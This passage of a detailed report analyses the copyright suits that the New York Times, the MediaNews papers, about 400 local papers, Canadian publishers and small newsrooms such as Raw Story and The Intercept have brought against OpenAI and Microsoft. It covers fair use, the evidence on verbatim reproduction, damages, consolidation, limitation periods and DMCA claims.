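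Copyright protects wording, not facts, which makes the publishers' case harder. If a reader gets a football score from ChatGPT instead of the sports page, the newspaper loses a visit, but not necessarily because of infringement. Turley's message is about finished products, so OpenAI can reply that it has little bearing on whether training was lawful. The publishers have to persuade the court that the products compete with them because OpenAI copied their articles, not just because the products convey the news.

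The records also raised questions about paywalls. A newspaper that charges for access has not offered its articles free to everyone, which would undermine any claim that it had silently permitted their use. The DMCA also forbids certain ways of getting around technical barriers to copyrighted work, and breaking that rule would be a separate violation whatever the court decides about fair use. In *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Alan Chapell, a privacy and technology consultant, said that evidence of deliberate circumvention would make OpenAI's position considerably worse and that Turley's remark "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". Another lawyer considered the documents damaging but not decisive, because courts have accepted some AI training as transformative. The second view seems safer, since both California judges who had ruled on training by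 then had found it lawful on the facts before them.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's defence

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all moved for summary judgment on 4 September 2026, as PPC Land reported. OpenAI argued in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that it had collected text from all over the internet, including the nonprofit Common Crawl's public archive of billions of web pages, and had not singled out news. It said the publishers wrote their articles for people to read, while it used them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world so that its models could write new text. It called this purpose highly transformative and added that news articles are largely factual, which helps it on the second fair use factor.

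Most of its evidence concerns regurgitation. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim matches in the 20 million conversations, and the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages they identified were 29 and 43 words. OpenAI's expert also asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. He then tried to extract 19 articles with over 9,400 adversarial prompts and recovered an average of 2.3% of the text.

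Experts for the Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis, a digital media company, ran over 250 million prompts to try to recover articles from the models, some on versions that the public cannot use. OpenAI says the experts recovered pieces of fewer than 2.6% of the articles in question, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those.

These percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim matches, and the publishers say that OpenAI has compressed tens of billions. If the publishers are right that the sample underrepresents conversations involving close paraphrases of articles or Browse, the counts are also poor evidence of how common those conversations are. Still, the evidence weakens the picture of ChatGPT as a way to read the Times without paying, since most people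 evidently use it for something else.

On market harm, OpenAI relied on Avi Goldfarb, an economist who studied individual users before and after they started using ChatGPT. He found no effect on their visits to the sites of the Times, the Daily News papers or Ziff Davis. The publishers' experts criticised his method, but OpenAI says they offered no measurements showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. His findings do not contradict Microsoft's click-through figures, because he studied a different product and looked at whether people visited a site by any route.

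OpenAI also pointed to the Times's growing revenue and record number of subscribers to argue that the business has suffered no harm. The financial success that allows the Times to afford the lawsuit therefore also gives OpenAI an argument against it. A struggling local paper might have stronger evidence of losses, but it would still need to show that AI had caused them.

OpenAI defended Browse as fair use and also argued that it had an implied licence, meaning permission a publisher gives by its conduct rather than in writing. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reported that Microsoft argued fair use for the model behind Copilot.

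OpenAI cites the two California rulings, which came from authors' lawsuits against the AI company Anthropic and Facebook's owner, Meta, as proof that training is transformative. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times replied that the authors in those cases had not shown AI products competing with their work, and that a New York judge should follow the Supreme Court and the New York federal appeals court instead.

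The publishers set out their fuller answer in a 76-page brief on 23 October, summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They argued that a chatbot that tells people the news has the same purpose as a newspaper. They said the defendants' experts admit that the models did not need news articles to learn general language skills, which would leave the copying without a justification. They also denied granting an implied licence, arguing that copyright owners do not have to opt out and that the publishers had in any case objected in their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

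OpenAI has had some success in narrowing the case. It says Judge Stein dismissed further claims by the Times and Ziff Davis on 6 August 2026. On 6 October the court granted a motion to strike after OpenAI pointed out that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed paying for a key study they cited. The plaintiffs withdrew the study. OpenAI does not name these plaintiffs, and in these proceedings the term can cover book authors as well as publishers. None of these orders decided whether training or Browse is fair use.

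### The government and other outsiders

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI. The Intercept, which is itself suing OpenAI, published the text in *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The department argued that judges must assess each use of a work separately. It said training makes copies that the public never sees, so training alone cannot replace an article. If a chatbot later reproduces an article, the department said, that is a different use that courts can judge case by case.

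The department also attacked the theory of market dilution, under which AI harms authors by flooding the market with competing text. Its example was the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. If dilution counted as harm, the department argued, Didion would have owed Hemingway damages whenever she published her own work. The comparison leaves out scale. One of the California judges had taken dilution seriously because a model can produce more competing work than any human imitator could.

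The department warned that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, which can pay them, and old media companies, which own the most text. It thought damages should be limited even if some answers infringe, because "a tiny sliver" of copied output could not justify massive liability for everything else. A Times spokesperson told WIRED that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work those companies had stolen.

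The filing supports OpenAI only in part. The department conceded that some answers may not be transformative if they reconstruct a protected work, and it took no position on whether a licensing system would be practical. Lowenstein, a law firm advising clients on the filing, read it as urging courts to treat internal training separately from public outputs. A judge who adopted that rule could reject the Times's claim about training and still send its claims about ChatGPT's answers to a jury.

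On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs on its side, including the government's. According to Rijo, the others came from supporters including library associations, disability advocates, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, law professors, the investment firm Khosla Ventures, a comedian and two former members of Congress. In the accompanying post OpenAI accused the Times of pursuing "an undeserved payday". The range of supporters shows that the fair use argument has backing well beyond the technology industry, but OpenAI chose the excerpts and included none from briefs supporting the publishers.

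The post also omitted the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, which had asked the day before for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia agreed that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. In training, an article is one of billions of examples from which a model learns patterns. ChatGPT fetches a particular article because a user wants to know what is in it, and the answer may spare the user a visit to the page. Fetching is therefore much closer than training to the substitution Turley described.

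Wikimedia's position is probably the most natural compromise for the court. It would also change the value of the case, because training may have involved every article the publishers are suing over, while Browse affects only the ones ChatGPT looked up and used.

### What 10.8 million works could be worth

At the statutory minimum, the publishers' 10.8 million works would bring $8.1 billion, but a win could be worth far less.

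One reason is that publishers can't get statutory damages for works they registered too late. Another is the compilation rule, which lets OpenAI and Microsoft argue that a day's newspaper counts as one work, like an anthology, especially if the publisher registered the whole issue in a single step. The publishers argue that damages should be counted per article. Their case is helped by the fact that readers now mostly find articles one at a time online, and ChatGPT fetches them that way too.

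The table shows how much depends on such decisions. The half in the second row and the 150 articles per edition in the last are assumptions. OpenAI says the three publishers' experts could extract text from at most 2.6% of the articles, and the table applies that percentage to all the works.

| If the court counted | Works | Total at $750 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every article | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion |
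| Only the half registered in time | 5.4 million | $4.05 billion |
| Only articles that a model partly reproduced (2.6%) | 281,000 | $211 million |
| Each edition of 150 articles as one work | 72,000 | $54 million |

The award could still be large with a smaller number of works. The court can award up to $30,000 per work without finding that the copying was wilful, which would come to $2.16 billion for the 72,000 editions. The publishers could ask for more if they proved wilfulness, but OpenAI would cite the California rulings and the Justice Department's support as evidence that it reasonably believed it was acting lawfully.

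All the news plaintiffs would also share the award according to whose works were infringed. In the lowest case in the table, the Times would need about three-fifths of the total to recover the roughly $33 million that this suit may have cost it by September 2026, unless the court ordered the defendants to pay the Times's legal fees. If Judge Stein finds that both training and Browse were fair use, the only infringement claims left will be those over passages that the models reproduced from their training data.

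Axios reported in September that the judge was expected to rule within months and that any trial could begin in 2027. No decision on fair use had been reported by early December 2026. If the case goes to trial, the Times will also have to pay for that, and very probably for an appeal, since neither side is likely to accept a first ruling with so much money at stake.

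## Newspapers that share a lawsuit: the Daily News group, 400 local papers and the Canadian publishers

Other publishers can avoid some of the costs the Times has paid because the federal courts handle most of the American suits against OpenAI together. Some newspapers have cut their costs further by suing as a group, which lets them split the cost of finding out what OpenAI did. But each paper still has to prove what it owns, and that is hardest for small publishers, many of which never registered their articles.

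### The Daily News and its sister papers

On 30 April 2024, four months after the Times, eight daily newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the same Manhattan court. They were the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the Denver Post, the St. Paul Pioneer Press, the Orlando Sentinel and Sun Sentinel in Florida, and the San Jose Mercury News and Orange County Register in California. All eight belong to MediaNews Group, a chain owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital, according to Reuters' *US newspapers sue OpenAI for copyright infringement over AI training* (2024). Steven Lieberman is the lawyer for all eight. Until then the Times had been the only major newspaper to sue an AI company over copyright, according to Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement* (2024), while the Financial Times, the Associated Press and others had signed licensing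 deals.

Newspapers with one owner avoid most of the difficulty of suing jointly. Alden can choose one legal team, set one budget and decide by itself whether to settle. Its papers needed only one complaint, and they can answer each of OpenAI's motions with one brief instead of eight. Alden is private and does not publish its legal costs, so outsiders cannot compare its spending with the Times's.

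On 26 November 2025, nine more papers that MediaNews owns or manages, including the Los Angeles Daily News, the San Diego Union-Tribune and the Boston Herald, filed a 119-page complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, as Maio reported in *9 more newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft, alleging stolen content*. Two weeks later, in an *Order* (2025), Judge Stein asked the nine papers why their case should not wait until he had ruled on summary judgment in four older cases, including the first Daily News suit. Waiting would suit Alden fairly well, because its first eight papers are already paying for the evidence that the other nine will need.

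### How consolidated proceedings work

When lawsuits in different parts of the country raise the same factual questions, a panel of federal judges can send them all to one judge for pretrial proceedings, which is called multidistrict litigation. OpenAI asked for the copyright cases to be handled this way in a California court. In April 2025, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) instead brought twelve suits together in New York, where eight of them were already pending.

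The panel expected every case to need much the same evidence about how OpenAI and Microsoft trained their models, and probably some of the same experts. By then, the lawyers had taken only four depositions and needed at least forty more in the authors' class actions alone. They had failed to agree on how to avoid questioning the same witnesses repeatedly.

If a newspaper sues later in Manhattan, Judge Stein can add its case to the group directly. If it sues elsewhere, the panel issues a conditional transfer order, which takes effect unless a party objects successfully. The newspaper companies Emmerich Newspapers and Boone Newsmedia both sued in Mississippi. By November 2026 the panel had conditionally transferred Emmerich's case but not Boone's, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks copyright suits against AI companies.

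Judge Stein then decides whether the new case proceeds with the active ones or waits. Active cases follow one timetable, and their lawyers can use the same testimony and documents. The publishers also argue their common points jointly, as they did in the 76-page brief on fair use. If a suit that began in another district reaches trial, it normally goes back there.

The cases remain separate, and each publisher can win or lose its own. In April 2025, for example, Judge Stein let the Daily News group keep a DMCA claim that the Times had lost, as Bloomberg Law noted in *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk*.

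The cases share a great deal of work. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported that in March 2026 the parties told Judge Stein they had completed thousands of written requests for evidence, produced more than a million documents and taken over 180 depositions. They also expected to exchange 35 to 40 expert reports. These totals cover the authors' cases as well as the newspapers', and some of the depositions were presumably of the plaintiffs' own staff.

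The table shows which costs a group of publishers can divide.

| Work | Who has to pay for it |
|---|---|
| Questioning OpenAI's and Microsoft's staff | The group |
| Experts on how the models work | The group |
| Inspecting training data and chat logs | Partly the group, though each publisher must look for its own articles |
| Arguing fair use | Mostly the group |
| Proving ownership and registration | Each publisher |
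| Producing its own records and witnesses | Each publisher |
| Calculating its own losses | Each publisher |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, for example, that the publishers' joint sanctions motion rests on one OpenAI employee's deposition. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give both newspapers and authors 88 million logs of its models' output from before the company began filtering out copied text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she also ordered it to hand over parts of its president's journal. A single newspaper could have asked for the same material, but it would have had to pay all the legal costs itself.

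Proving ownership of articles can take more work when a newspaper uses freelancers. A newspaper generally owns what its employees write, but a freelancer's article may belong to the freelancer unless a contract transfers the rights. The New York Amsterdam News, one of the local papers now suing OpenAI, has about 18 full-time employees and 46 regular freelancers, and it may have to find a contract for each freelancer.

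Suppose the shared work in a case costs $20 million and each publisher must spend another $2 million proving its own claim. A publisher suing alone pays $22 million. If five publishers split the shared work equally, each pays $6 million, and if 35 do, each pays about $2.6 million. Each publisher pays more than $2 million no matter how many join, so sharing does not help a publisher whose claim is worth less than that.

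The news plaintiffs do not publish how they divide their bills. The Times had probably spent about $33 million on its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft by September 2026, even with other plaintiffs involved, so the publisher that leads a case does not necessarily save much. In some multidistrict cases, judges have made later plaintiffs pay part of what they recover to the lawyers who did the shared work. Judge Stein could do the same here, which would reduce what latecomers save.

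Consolidation also saves OpenAI money, which is presumably one reason the company asked for it. Otherwise, OpenAI might have had to prepare the same engineer for a dozen depositions and defend its training methods before several judges. Many separate suits would have been expensive for the publishers but also put more pressure on OpenAI to settle.

### The suit by nearly 400 local papers

On 24 June 2026, 35 publishers with nearly 400 local news outlets in 33 states sued OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. The lead plaintiff, Richner Communications, publishes the Long Island Herald. Its co-plaintiffs range from the Ogden Newspapers, a family-owned chain with about 1,400 employees, to Rye Media Partners, which has three employees and publishes the Rye Record. If the 35 publishers spent the same amount as the Times, an estimated $33 million, and split it equally, each would pay about $940,000.

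Matthew Platkin founded their law firm, Platkin LLP, in 2026 after four years as New Jersey's attorney general. This is the firm's first suit over the training of language models, according to the copyright blog Copyhype (2026). The firm called itself "mission-driven" in its press release, *Coalition of hundreds of local and regional newspapers sues OpenAI and Microsoft* (InsiderNJ, 2026), but did not disclose there or in the complaint how the publishers are paying it. A contingency fee seems likely, since few of these papers could pay by the hour for years. The complaint lists five of the firm's lawyers, far too few to repeat 180 depositions.

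Richner Communications' *Complaint* (2026) contains three claims. Five of the 35 publishers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing their copyrights. The same five accuse Microsoft and several OpenAI companies of profiting from infringement they could have stopped. All 35 accuse OpenAI of breaking the DMCA by removing copyright information from their articles. The DMCA claim is separate from copyright infringement and doesn't require copyright registration, although The Next Web's *Nearly 400 local newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright* described all three claims as copyright infringement.

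The five are the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Concord Publishing House, H.S. Gere & Sons, the New Mexican and Newspapers of New Hampshire. They can sue for infringement because they list registered works. The other 30 have only the DMCA claim, so they have no claim against Microsoft. For now, the infringement case therefore covers far fewer than the coalition's nearly 400 newspapers. At least one of the 30, the publisher of the Brooklyn Daily Eagle, says it also owns registered works, and the publishers have reserved the right to add more registrations.

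The publishers' own investigation was fairly cheap. A technical consultant working for their lawyers searched two public datasets for text from their websites. OpenWebText approximates the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and C4 is a filtered version of the Common Crawl archive from 2019. The publishers say that C4 contains more than 115 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) of their text, and the figures for the individual publishers add up to about 129 million.

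These searches are good evidence that OpenAI probably copied the papers' articles, because it has said it trained GPT-3 on Common Crawl. They are weaker evidence of which articles it copied, because OpenAI applied its own filter to the archive. The publishers will need OpenAI's training data to settle which ones it copied, and the Times and the Daily News have spent two years fighting for access to it.

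The local papers also cite other publishers' tests as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their work. In those tests, by the Times, the Daily News group and others, OpenAI's models repeated long passages of news articles. The local papers say OpenAI has since withdrawn those models from public use, so they can only infer that the models would have repeated their own articles too. The inference is rather weak, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and other websites are less likely to have copied a report on a school board in Idaho than a famous investigation by the Times.

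A later plaintiff can also copy legal arguments that have already worked. The local papers note that similar claims have survived motions to dismiss and that OpenAI and Microsoft accepted the New York court's authority in earlier cases. A final judgment for the Times may help them further, because under the Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore*, a court can sometimes hold a defendant to findings it lost on in an earlier case, even when a different plaintiff is suing. A win for OpenAI would not formally bind publishers that took no part in the case, but the same judge would be unlikely to rule differently for them on the same facts.

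But the Supreme Court warned against giving this advantage to plaintiffs who could easily have joined the earlier case and chose to wait. The local papers could argue that they couldn't afford to join earlier, or that by 2026 the active cases were too far along for them to join.

Five days after the local papers sued, Judge Stein asked them why he should not pause their case until he had ruled on summary judgment (Mealey's, *Judge*, 2026). In April he had paused suits by Encyclopaedia Britannica and the data company Gracenote with both sides' agreement (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits*, 2026). A pause would let the local papers put off most of the cost of discovery until they know whether fair use defeats their infringement claims.

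### The three-year deadline

The limitation period is the main reason for a publisher to sue before the Times's case ends, even if waiting costs little. Section 507 of the US copyright statute gives an owner three years to sue after a claim arises, and the same deadline applies to DMCA claims.

Most federal appeals courts, including the one that covers New York, count the three years from when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have. The Supreme Court has not decided whether this rule is correct. But in *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024) it held that an owner whose claim is timely under the rule can recover damages for infringement that happened more than three years before the suit. Each new act of copying also starts its own three-year period.

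The local papers can therefore sue over anything OpenAI copied after 24 June 2023, but will find it harder to sue over earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The consultant's searches concern the kinds of data used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the papers' most specific evidence is about the copying they are most likely to be too late to sue over.

They answer that OpenAI's secrecy made it practically impossible to learn what its models were trained on. They say the company stopped disclosing meaningful details of its training data with GPT-3 and declined to describe the data at all when it released GPT-4. OpenAI could reply that its GPT-3 paper named Common Crawl as a source, and that any publisher could have searched that public archive for its own pages, as the consultant later did.

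A court would have to decide when a reasonably careful publisher should have known. The table gives three possibilities and assumes that nothing extends the deadline.

| Event | Deadline three years later | Newspaper suits filed in time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | May 2023 | None |
| ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2025 | The Times and both MediaNews groups |
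| The Times's lawsuit, 27 December 2023 | 27 December 2026 | Also the 35 local publishers |

The first date is probably too early. In April 2025 Judge Stein refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the Times's and the Daily News's claims over copying that took place more than three years before they sued. He has not yet decided when every other publisher should have known about the copying, and a paper that sued in 2026 will find it harder to explain the delay than one that sued in 2024.

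Timing may explain some of the recent filings. The second group of MediaNews papers sued four days before the third anniversary of ChatGPT's release, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that a U.S. News & World Report suit joined the consolidated proceedings the same week as theirs. Newsday, a Long Island daily, sued in September 2026 (D'Auria, 2026, *Newsday sues OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright infringement*), and USA Today followed while the older cases were in summary judgment.

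Filing a complaint stops the legal time limit from running on the claims in it, even if the judge then pauses the case. A publisher that sues later than others can therefore preserve its claims by paying for a complaint, and let the others pay for the evidence. A publisher that waits for the Times's result without filing may lose its claims over the older models.

### The Canadian publishers

In November 2024, five Canadian media organizations that normally compete with one another sued OpenAI together in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. The plaintiffs were Torstar (which publishes the Toronto Star), Postmedia, the Globe and Mail, the Canadian Press and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada. They accused OpenAI of copying their articles, getting around technical barriers on their websites and breaking their terms of use.

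The publishers asked for C$20,000 per work, the most that Canada's Copyright Act allows for commercial infringement without proof of a loss. The usual minimum is C$500, so the award for 10,000 articles would be between C$5 million and C$200 million. A court can go below the minimum when a case involves many works and the total would be grossly out of proportion to the infringement, and OpenAI would surely ask it to. Canadian owners don't have to register their work to sue or to claim these damages, so the group avoids the problem that keeps 30 of the 35 American local publishers out of the infringement claims.

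OpenAI tried to stop the Canadian publishers' case before the court considered copyright, arguing that it had trained its models outside Canada and that the dispute belonged in an American court. In November 2025 Justice Jessica Kimmel ruled that the Ontario court could hear the case, but she did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright. By then the publishers had spent almost a year establishing where they could sue, an expense the Times never had.

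OpenAI's main defence in Canada will probably be fair dealing, which is narrower in form than American fair use. The company must first show that it copied for a purpose the statute allows, such as research, and then that the copying was fair. Parliament could also change the law before the case ends. Copyhype reported that in June 2026 Canadian news and cultural groups asked the government to promise not to exempt AI training from copyright, after the government published an AI strategy that did not mention the subject.

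Under the loser-pays rule, the group's members split their own legal bill and the risk of having to pay OpenAI's. The first column below repeats the earlier example of a publisher that spends $5 million on an $8 million claim while the AI company spends $20 million. The second column assumes that five such publishers can bring a joint case for the same total of $5 million.

| | One publisher | Five publishers together |
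|---|---|---|
| Value of the claims | $8 million | $40 million |
| Gain if they win | $6 million | $38 million |
| Loss if they lose | $17 million | $17 million, or $3.4 million each |
| Chance of winning needed to break even | 74% | 31% |

The joint case would cost somewhat more than a single one, because each publisher has to prove its own rights. But the five together can reasonably bring a case that none of them should bring alone, since the possible award grows with each publisher that joins and OpenAI's costs hardly change.

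If publishers sue together and lose, a court can make them jointly responsible for the winner's costs, so if one becomes insolvent, the others may have to pay its share. They can agree in advance how to divide the costs, but the agreement only works if each publisher can pay its part.

### Where interests and archives differ

The 35 American publishers share a law firm, but they have no common owner who can settle for them all. American lawyers' professional rules bar a firm from settling several clients' claims as a package unless each client agrees in writing, knowing what the others will get. A chain that wants cash now and a family paper that wants a licence for future work may not both accept the same offer.

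They would also have to agree on how to divide the money. The table shows what four of them would receive from a hypothetical $10 million settlement, before legal fees. The last two columns use the amount of each publisher's text in C4, because the number of articles each one could claim is not public.

| Publisher | Equal shares | By amount of text | By amount of text, registered publishers only |
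|---|---|---|---|
| The Ogden Newspapers | $286,000 | $5.5 million | $0 |
| Arkansas Democrat-Gazette | $286,000 | $162,000 | $2.7 million |
| Rye Media Partners | $286,000 | $9,200 | $0 |
| The New Mexican | $286,000 | $26 | $440 |

Ogden accounts for more than half of the text the consultant found but is not part of the infringement claims. The five publishers that are part of those claims account for only about 6%. The New Mexican, which has 150 employees and publishes a daily paper founded in 1849, has only 334 tokens in C4, or perhaps 250 words. C4 covers a single snapshot of the web, so OpenAI may well have copied far more of the paper from elsewhere. But each of these publishers has good reason to prefer a different formula.

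Platkin has raised the same problem between his clients and larger plaintiffs, saying it would be unfair if the litigation ended in an arrangement that helped only the biggest companies, according to CentrumXP, a Polish technology site. The Times and OpenAI could settle at any time without the local papers. OpenAI would then no longer face its best-funded opponent, and the remaining publishers would have to pay for any work the Times's lawyers had been doing.

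Publishers can lose control of a case even without a settlement. The Times, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting all opposed bringing the newspaper and author suits together, arguing that their own cases were too different and too far advanced, but the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation overruled them. Judge Stein now sets the schedule for all of the suits. In November 2026 he gave the active news plaintiffs until the 25th to seek summary judgment on ChatGPT's answers and its use of live web pages, with the last brief due on 18 December, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported. He has paused other publishers' cases until the active ones are decided, leaving the active plaintiffs to choose the arguments until then.

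Joining the active group gives a publisher more influence, but the publisher has to keep up with the group. Ziff Davis sued in April 2025, more than a year after the Times. In December, Judge Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) paused its claims over newer models that were not yet part of the consolidated litigation. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, OpenAI then asked him to pause Ziff Davis's whole case, alleging that the publisher had fallen behind in discovery. Ziff Davis, a large digital publisher, remained in the active group and had its own experts test the models. A newsroom with six employees would struggle to meet the same deadlines.

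The archives differ partly because of choices publishers made years ago. Nieman Lab (2024) explained that a print newspaper can pay one fee a month to register everything it published in that month's issues. The Copyright Office's system therefore suited the local papers' printed editions better than websites, but most of the 35 publishers have listed no registrations.

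## Small newsrooms without registered copyrights: Raw Story, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting

Thirty of the 35 local publishers could accuse OpenAI only of removing copyright information from their articles, because they had listed no registered works. Three small newsrooms, Raw Story, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), had already made that claim when they sued OpenAI in the first half of 2024. At the time, a site that published news every day could hardly afford to register its articles. All three suits were still pending in early December 2026, but none had reached trial.

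### What registration demanded of a news site

A print newspaper could register a month of issues for one fee, but the Copyright Office had no such option for websites until July 2024. A site could register its articles one at a time, for $65 each, or register the whole site again whenever it changed. According to MediaPost's *Copyright Office Streamlines Registration Process For Online News*, the News/Media Alliance, a trade association, said publishers had to submit their complete websites each day. The office's bulk option for short online texts excluded work that employees write for an employer, which covers most journalism.

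Raw Story (2026), a progressive site that covers US politics, says it publishes 40 to 60 original articles a day. If it published 50 a day, registering every article would have cost about $1.2 million a year in fees. Registering the site once a day would have cost about $24,000 a year, and someone would have had to prepare 365 copies of it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Group Registration of Updates to a News Website* (2024) created a much cheaper option, which lets a publisher register all of a calendar month's updates to its site with one application. The publisher submits samples, such as the home page, instead of the whole site. The law firm Steptoe's *US Copyright Office Proposes to Create New Copyright Group Registration Option* gave the proposed fee as $95, or $1,140 a year if a publisher files every month.

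The cheap registration also limits what a publisher can win. It covers the site as a collective work, which counts as one work for statutory damages. Steptoe put the ceiling at $150,000 per infringer. If a court treated each month as one work, a publisher that had registered a full year could recover at most $1.8 million, and would have to prove that the copying was wilful to get that much.

At first the option was also limited to sites that covered a broad range of subjects, which may have excluded political sites such as Raw Story. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) changed the definition in August. Sites devoted to sports, finance or culture now clearly qualify, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Copyright Office Adopts Rule to Expand Group Registration Option for Online News*.

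The option came too late for these three newsrooms to get statutory damages over OpenAI's early models. It became available almost five months after Raw Story and The Intercept sued, and years after OpenAI had collected the data for those models.

### The claim over missing bylines

The DMCA's ban on removing copyright information, section 1202(b)(1) of the US copyright statute, covers a work's title, its author's name and its copyright notice. The statute calls these "copyright management information", or CMI. An owner can sue without having registered the copyright, and can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proving a loss. The court may also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees.

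The claim is harder to prove than ordinary infringement in one respect, because it depends on what the defendant intended and knew. A publisher suing OpenAI has to show three things:

1. Its articles carried the information when OpenAI collected them.
2. OpenAI removed the information intentionally and without permission.
3. OpenAI knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that removing it would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement.

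Lawyers call the last two requirements "double scienter". Debevoise's *Journalists' Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024) described them as a difficult hurdle that had already defeated other plaintiffs. Even if a company deliberately deletes bylines because they clutter its data, the publisher must still connect the deletion to infringement.

The Intercept alleged that OpenAI had used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract the main text of web pages. Such programs discard menus, advertisements and footers, and can remove a byline or copyright notice along with them. OpenAI can reply that it wanted clean text and wasn't trying to hide where the text came from. The Intercept answers that OpenAI chose tools it knew would remove bylines and copyright notices.

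The potential award explains why the claim attracted small publishers. The table gives the lowest possible award under each way of counting for a hypothetical site that published 50 articles a day for a year, all of which OpenAI copied.

| Claim | What the court counts | Number | Minimum award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement, registered monthly and on time | Each month as one work | 12 | $9,000 |
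| Infringement, registered monthly and on time | Each day's update as one work | 365 | $273,750 |
| Removal of CMI, no registration | Each article as one violation | 18,250 | $45.6 million |

OpenAI would surely dispute the last row. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that sending one altered photograph to more than a thousand subscribers was a single violation. OpenAI could argue that it likewise processed a whole dataset in one act. The analogy is imperfect because that case involved one photograph and these involve thousands of separate articles.

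The claim also seemed to avoid fair use, which is a defence to infringement. The Canadian copyright lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Copyright management information insights from Raw Story v OpenAI*, thought that Raw Story had sued over CMI alone for this reason. But fair use still matters under the third requirement, because if training on articles is lawful, removing a byline before training does not conceal any infringement. A California judge rejected the authors' CMI claim against Meta on that ground in June 2025, and OpenAI cites his decision in its motion for summary judgment.

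### Raw Story and the injury requirement

Raw Story and its sister site AlterNet sued in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had removed copyright management information (CMI) from thousands of their articles before training ChatGPT on them. OpenAI argued that the two sites had no right to sue because the removal had not injured them.

Under the US Constitution, a federal court can hear a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot sue merely because the defendant broke a statute. The harm must also resemble one that courts have traditionally recognised. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals, and only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to businesses could sue over the error.

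Judge Colleen McMahon applied similar reasoning to Raw Story in November 2024. She held that the CMI provisions target the spread of works without their copyright information, and that the publishers had not shown that anyone outside OpenAI had seen the stripped copies. They had alleged no "actual adverse effects" from the removal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now*. They also could not seek an order removing their articles from ChatGPT, because she thought it unlikely to reproduce any one of them after training on so much other text. In her view, their real grievance was that OpenAI had used their journalism without paying for it, which this part of the DMCA does not address. Sookman noted that no court had previously dismissed a CMI claim for lack of injury.

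Later that month another judge in the same court let The Intercept's nearly identical claim proceed. In April 2025 Raw Story and AlterNet asked Judge Stein, who by then had all the cases, to reconsider Judge McMahon's ruling, pointing out that every other group of plaintiffs had survived the same challenge. He refused in June. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), he reasoned that the ruling was final, that a conflict between two judges was not an extraordinary circumstance that justified reopening it, and that the publishers' remedy was to appeal.

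They did so, and on 4 December 2026 the federal appeals court in New York revived the suit by a vote of two to one (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that the publishers had plausibly alleged that OpenAI copied their articles without authorisation while removing the CMI. Courts have long recognised unauthorised copying as an injury. The majority left open whether losing the CMI is an injury in itself.

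Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the information had stayed attached. The objection is serious, because an article with its byline intact would have been just as useful to OpenAI and brought Raw Story just as little money. But to have standing to sue, a plaintiff needs only some injury from the violation, even if it isn't the main loss. If the program that drops the byline works by making a new copy of the text, the removal did produce an unauthorised copy.

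The decision binds Judge Stein, so OpenAI will also find it harder to raise the injury argument against The Intercept, CIR and the 30 local publishers that have only a CMI claim. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. Raw Story spent nearly all of the two years and nine months since it first sued establishing that it could sue, and it may now file an amended complaint.

### The Intercept

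The Intercept, a nonprofit that publishes only online, also sued in February 2024. Its case first went to Judge Jed Rakoff, who let part of it continue that November and explained why in an opinion (Rakoff, 2025).

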